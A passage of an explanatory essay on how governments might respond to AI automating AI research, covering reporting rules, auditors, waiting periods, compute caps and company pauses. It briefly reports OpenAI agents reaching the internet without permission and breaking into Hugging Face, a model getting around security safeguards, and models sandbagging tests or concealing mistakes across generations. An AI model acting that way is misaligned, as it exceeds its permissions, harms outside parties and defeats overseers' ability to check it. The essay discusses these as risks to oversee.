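| Limits on computing power | Governments with influence over chip supply | Speed and location |
| An agreement to postpone superintelligence | The United States and China, with most other countries | Height |
| Subsidies and prizes for chosen uses of AI | Governments | Reach |

### The September 2026 paper

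Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments should prepare for an explosion before anyone knows whether one will happen. The 22 people who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Hilary Greaves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark also signed it, in a personal capacity.

Part of the paper's evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The paper also estimates how many researchers AI could supply. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one test AI models used about 500,000 tokens on up to a working day's research. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers,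 with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading companies employ only thousands. But the estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems, which can't yet do the whole job.

Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress might accelerate if AI did all the research. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, and assume the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

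This calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, as the paper acknowledges. It also depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but it should less than double the pace because some of their work is duplicated. If λ and β were both half as large, the returns ratio would still be about 1.4, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They think AI hasn't yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

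They make three recommendations to governments:

- *Find out what is happening.* Governments should require companies to report on how far they have automated their research, and pay for independent measurement.
- *Develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion.* These include ways to slow or pause automated research, support for safety work and neglected medicines, and agreements that make war less likely.
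- *Prepare to adapt.* Governments should write emergency plans, learn to use AI safely in their own work, and strengthen the checks on whoever controls it.

Adapting takes time because some dangers spread faster than the defences against them. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time.

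Chan and colleagues end their paper by warning that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close." Laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to build, and the explosion might take months. This is convincing for treaties and new agencies but less so for blunt measures, since a government could order a data centre to shut down at any time if it knew which one. But a government that waits for the explosion to begin may not know when that is, because nobody has yet defined it precisely, as Chan and colleagues admit.

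### Reports and auditors

Much of the evidence a government would need exists only inside AI companies, which use their best models before anyone else does. Chan and colleagues say existing laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't say which figures to report. They want companies to disclose how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. The spending figures would help economists estimate the returns ratio.

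Ord suggests that companies report generation times, which would let regulators see a speedup that test scores can't show. If a company's generation time fell from six months to four and then to two, a regulator could see that the feedback loop was speeding up, even if each new model improved on its predecessor by no more than the previous one had.

Companies could also report figures that mean very little. If AI corrects a thousand typos and a person designs one experiment, AI has made 99.9% of the contributions by number. A company could make its generation time look longer by counting from an earlier stage of the work. Regulators would need common definitions and someone with enough access to check the records.

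Auditors who work inside AI companies could help steer an intelligence explosion. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants, and bank regulators work alongside bank staff. At an AI company, an auditor could see how managers decide to give a new model more access, whether anyone is monitoring it, and what has gone wrong. The auditor might also discover that the company was secretly training a model to favour its owners, which tests of the model's ability wouldn't reveal.

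But an auditor can have access without having independence or power. METR had access to Anthropic, but Anthropic decided what the public could read. An auditor who finds something dangerous also must be able to tell someone who can stop it. And if AI does the work of a million researchers, human auditors will be able to read almost none of it. They will need AI to read it for them, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

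### Waiting periods and speed limits

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law under which developers would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve its successors. Regulators could extend the wait, and safety work would be partly exempt. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that he compares waiting periods to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

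A compulsory wait slows the fastest feedback loops most. If a company takes 90 days to train a model, a 75-day wait makes each generation take 83% longer. If better AI cut training to 14 days, the same wait would make each generation take more than six times as long.

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, found a similar result in simulations (*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, 2026). The simulated agents search for discoveries by testing hypotheses, and the more intelligent agents choose better hypotheses. In a digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries required slow official approval, it finished only 2.8 times as fast.

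Growth could be rapid even with a wait between models. If each model were twice as capable as the last and a new one arrived every 75 days, AI would become almost thirty times as capable in a year.

Companies might respond to a waiting period by saving up their improvements and releasing fewer, more powerful models. This could be dangerous because, as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, bigger jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. A model that caused a small disaster might prompt people to prepare for a worse one, but not if the company had skipped that model.

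Governments could therefore combine the wait with a limit on how fast capability may rise. A limit of 10% a month would let AI become about three times as capable in a year. To enforce it, regulators would need an agreed measure that was accurate over a single month. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, from 1.3-fold to threefold, was far too wide for that. A company might also train a model to do badly on the official tests, or the model might learn to do so itself.

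OpenAI proposes using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as the closest equivalent to an IQ score for models. But Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their results are hard to compare. Even if they all used the same method, perplexity would measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it can do AI research.

### Pauses at set thresholds

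OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want a ceiling, raised in stages, on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Before each increase, a company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for the next stage, beginning with people's ability to see and understand what the model was doing. Progress could be fast while safety research went well but would otherwise have to stop.

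Someone has to define the stages and judge whether a company has met the conditions. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company that judges itself has a reason to be lenient, especially when it is close to a threshold, as Anthropic was when it estimated its own speed-up at just below its threshold of two.

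A pause in training large models also doesn't stop researchers from having ideas. If a company trains no large models for a year but its software keeps doubling in efficiency every 4.5 months, the software will be more than six times as efficient by the end of the year. The pause would give people an extra year to prepare, but the next model might then be a much bigger jump than any before it.

Luuk would rather limit what AI agents can do and know than how intelligent they are. An agent without access to a laboratory can't run experiments there, and physical experiments take time however intelligent the agent is. He accepts that this protection is weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research.

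Digital barriers can also fail. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test. They set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection.

### Computing power and an international agreement

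Governments can regulate computing power more easily than ideas, because advanced chips are expensive, specialised and made by only a few companies. But limiting the supply of new chips might not prevent a software intelligence explosion, which doesn't need them. Export restrictions would probably affect where an explosion happened more than whether it happened. Stopping one would require governments to control how companies used the chips they already had.

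Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would do this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called. The United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, possibly for decades. Its main rules would be:

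- Nobody may train a model using more than 10^24 calculations. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 requires approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Governments would track new chips and search for existing ones.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to enforce.

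If each of the 16 chips did 400 trillion useful calculations a second, they would take about five years to reach the limit of 10^24, so one small hidden group of chips wouldn't be much use. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one the way R1 was trained.

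The limit would become less effective as software improved. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, then after three years 10^24 calculations would achieve as much as 256 times that number would today. So the treaty also has to restrict research, which is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can look for a data centre's electricity use, but two researchers can discuss a better algorithm in private.

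Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty, people would go without some of AI's benefits, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might use the system to become more authoritarian. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing to superintelligence is worse and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller could reasonably reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

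They don't think one country can achieve much alone. If only the United States paused, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody made other countries comply, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### What companies and governments have tried

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Among them were Amodei, Pachocki, Clark and Dean Ball, who worries about rules against weak recursion. The signatures show that concern is common inside the companies, but they don't oblige the companies to do anything. One signatory, Jacob Coxon, later resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with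 people's lives.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that for two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models it planned to release, while it improved its security and monitoring. It also reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold. In early September, Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, called for "extreme caution" and said he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026).

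In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies, then agreeing on safety standards among democracies, and eventually reaching global agreements. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the evaluators and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

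The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). No court can enforce the accord, and these terms do not address how fast companies develop AI.

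The companies went further on 30 November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic postponed its next model's *pretraining* by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic also said that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

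This restriction is real but small. It would make a 90-day generation 16% longer, and smaller-scale research is continuing during the six-week delay. In UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei says the delay will last longer if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. More than a hundred employees are also moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who already have. He thinks voluntary measures aren't enough and that only a law can ensure everyone complies.

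OpenAI's experience supports him, since it said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Companies that agreed to slow down together might also break competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether companies could legally do this.

### The case against slowing down

Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. If the American lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a six-week delay would use up almost a quarter of it. Even a short lead could become decisive if progress accelerated.

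This argument is strong against slowing down alone, but weaker against a joint agreement that each side could verify. Altman and Pachocki call for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. A lead would also be little use to a country that lost control of its own AI. Still, nobody has shown that the United States and China could verify such an agreement well enough to trust it, and a side that wrongly believed the other was complying could lose its lead for nothing.

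Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also disagrees that the industry needs to slow down. UA.News points out that he has a financial interest, because fewer new models would mean fewer chip orders.

Critics also accuse the companies that want to slow down of acting in their own interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would protect it from competitors. When Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of pausing, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) observed that a pause would be convenient for a company whose revenue would continue during it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies to critics like Sacks that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

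These motives don't show whether a slowdown is a good idea, because a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make everyone safer. It makes more sense to look at the rule itself. Amodei wants it to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators decide where that is. This leaves open the important question of which companies the rule would cover. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could also let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

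The most serious harm from delay may be that people would have to wait for AI's benefits. Suppose advanced AI would lead to treatments that saved a million lives a year. A one-year delay would then result in about a million deaths that the treatments would have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average than were lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000. People who take extinction seriously will think that threshold is low. But a delay might not reduce the risk if a less careful developer took the lead or nobody used the extra time well.

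### When institutions are slower than AI

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Bengio has a similar worry, saying in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that AI is advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

People usually learn to control a new technology by trial and error. Something goes wrong, investigators find the cause, and new rules prevent it from happening again. This works only if the rules take effect before the technology has changed too much for them to be useful.

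Suppose an auditor examines a company's best AI system every January, but a successor arrives every three months. Nobody audits the systems that arrive in April, July and October. If April's system has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to conceal its mistakes, it might pass the flaw on to July's system while helping to build it, and the flaw might spread in the same way to the system the auditor examines the following January. If each system is twice as capable as the last, that system will be 16 times as capable as the one she examined a year earlier, and it may be much better at hiding the flaw.

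A more skilful auditor who came once a year would still miss three systems out of four. The company could instead be required to pass an audit before each new system worked on its successor. If the audit took two months, each generation would take at least that long. But the company would have a strong incentive to press for quicker audits, particularly if a competitor's took only two weeks.

Governments face the same problem. If officials take two months to notice a danger, three to agree on a response and one to carry it out, they will be responding to a system that is already two generations old. They could save some of this time by agreeing on the response in advance. For example, a law could automatically impose a 90-day wait whenever a company's generation time fell below two months. The law might sometimes impose a wait by mistake, and companies might manipulate their figures to avoid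 one, but legislators wouldn't have to start negotiating in the middle of an explosion.

Some preparations would be useful even if no intelligence explosion happened. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 "low-regret" proposals from the think tank IFP that are meant to give governments more options as companies automate AI research. Chan and colleagues recommend war games, which could show officials how long their decisions take.

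Christiano thinks people should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later, when stopping matters most. One objection is that a month's delay might be worth more later, when AI is more dangerous and each month brings more progress. A company with a six-month lead can use it up only once, so the company might prefer to save it. But saving the lead will help only if the company has a reliable way to stop by the time it needs one.
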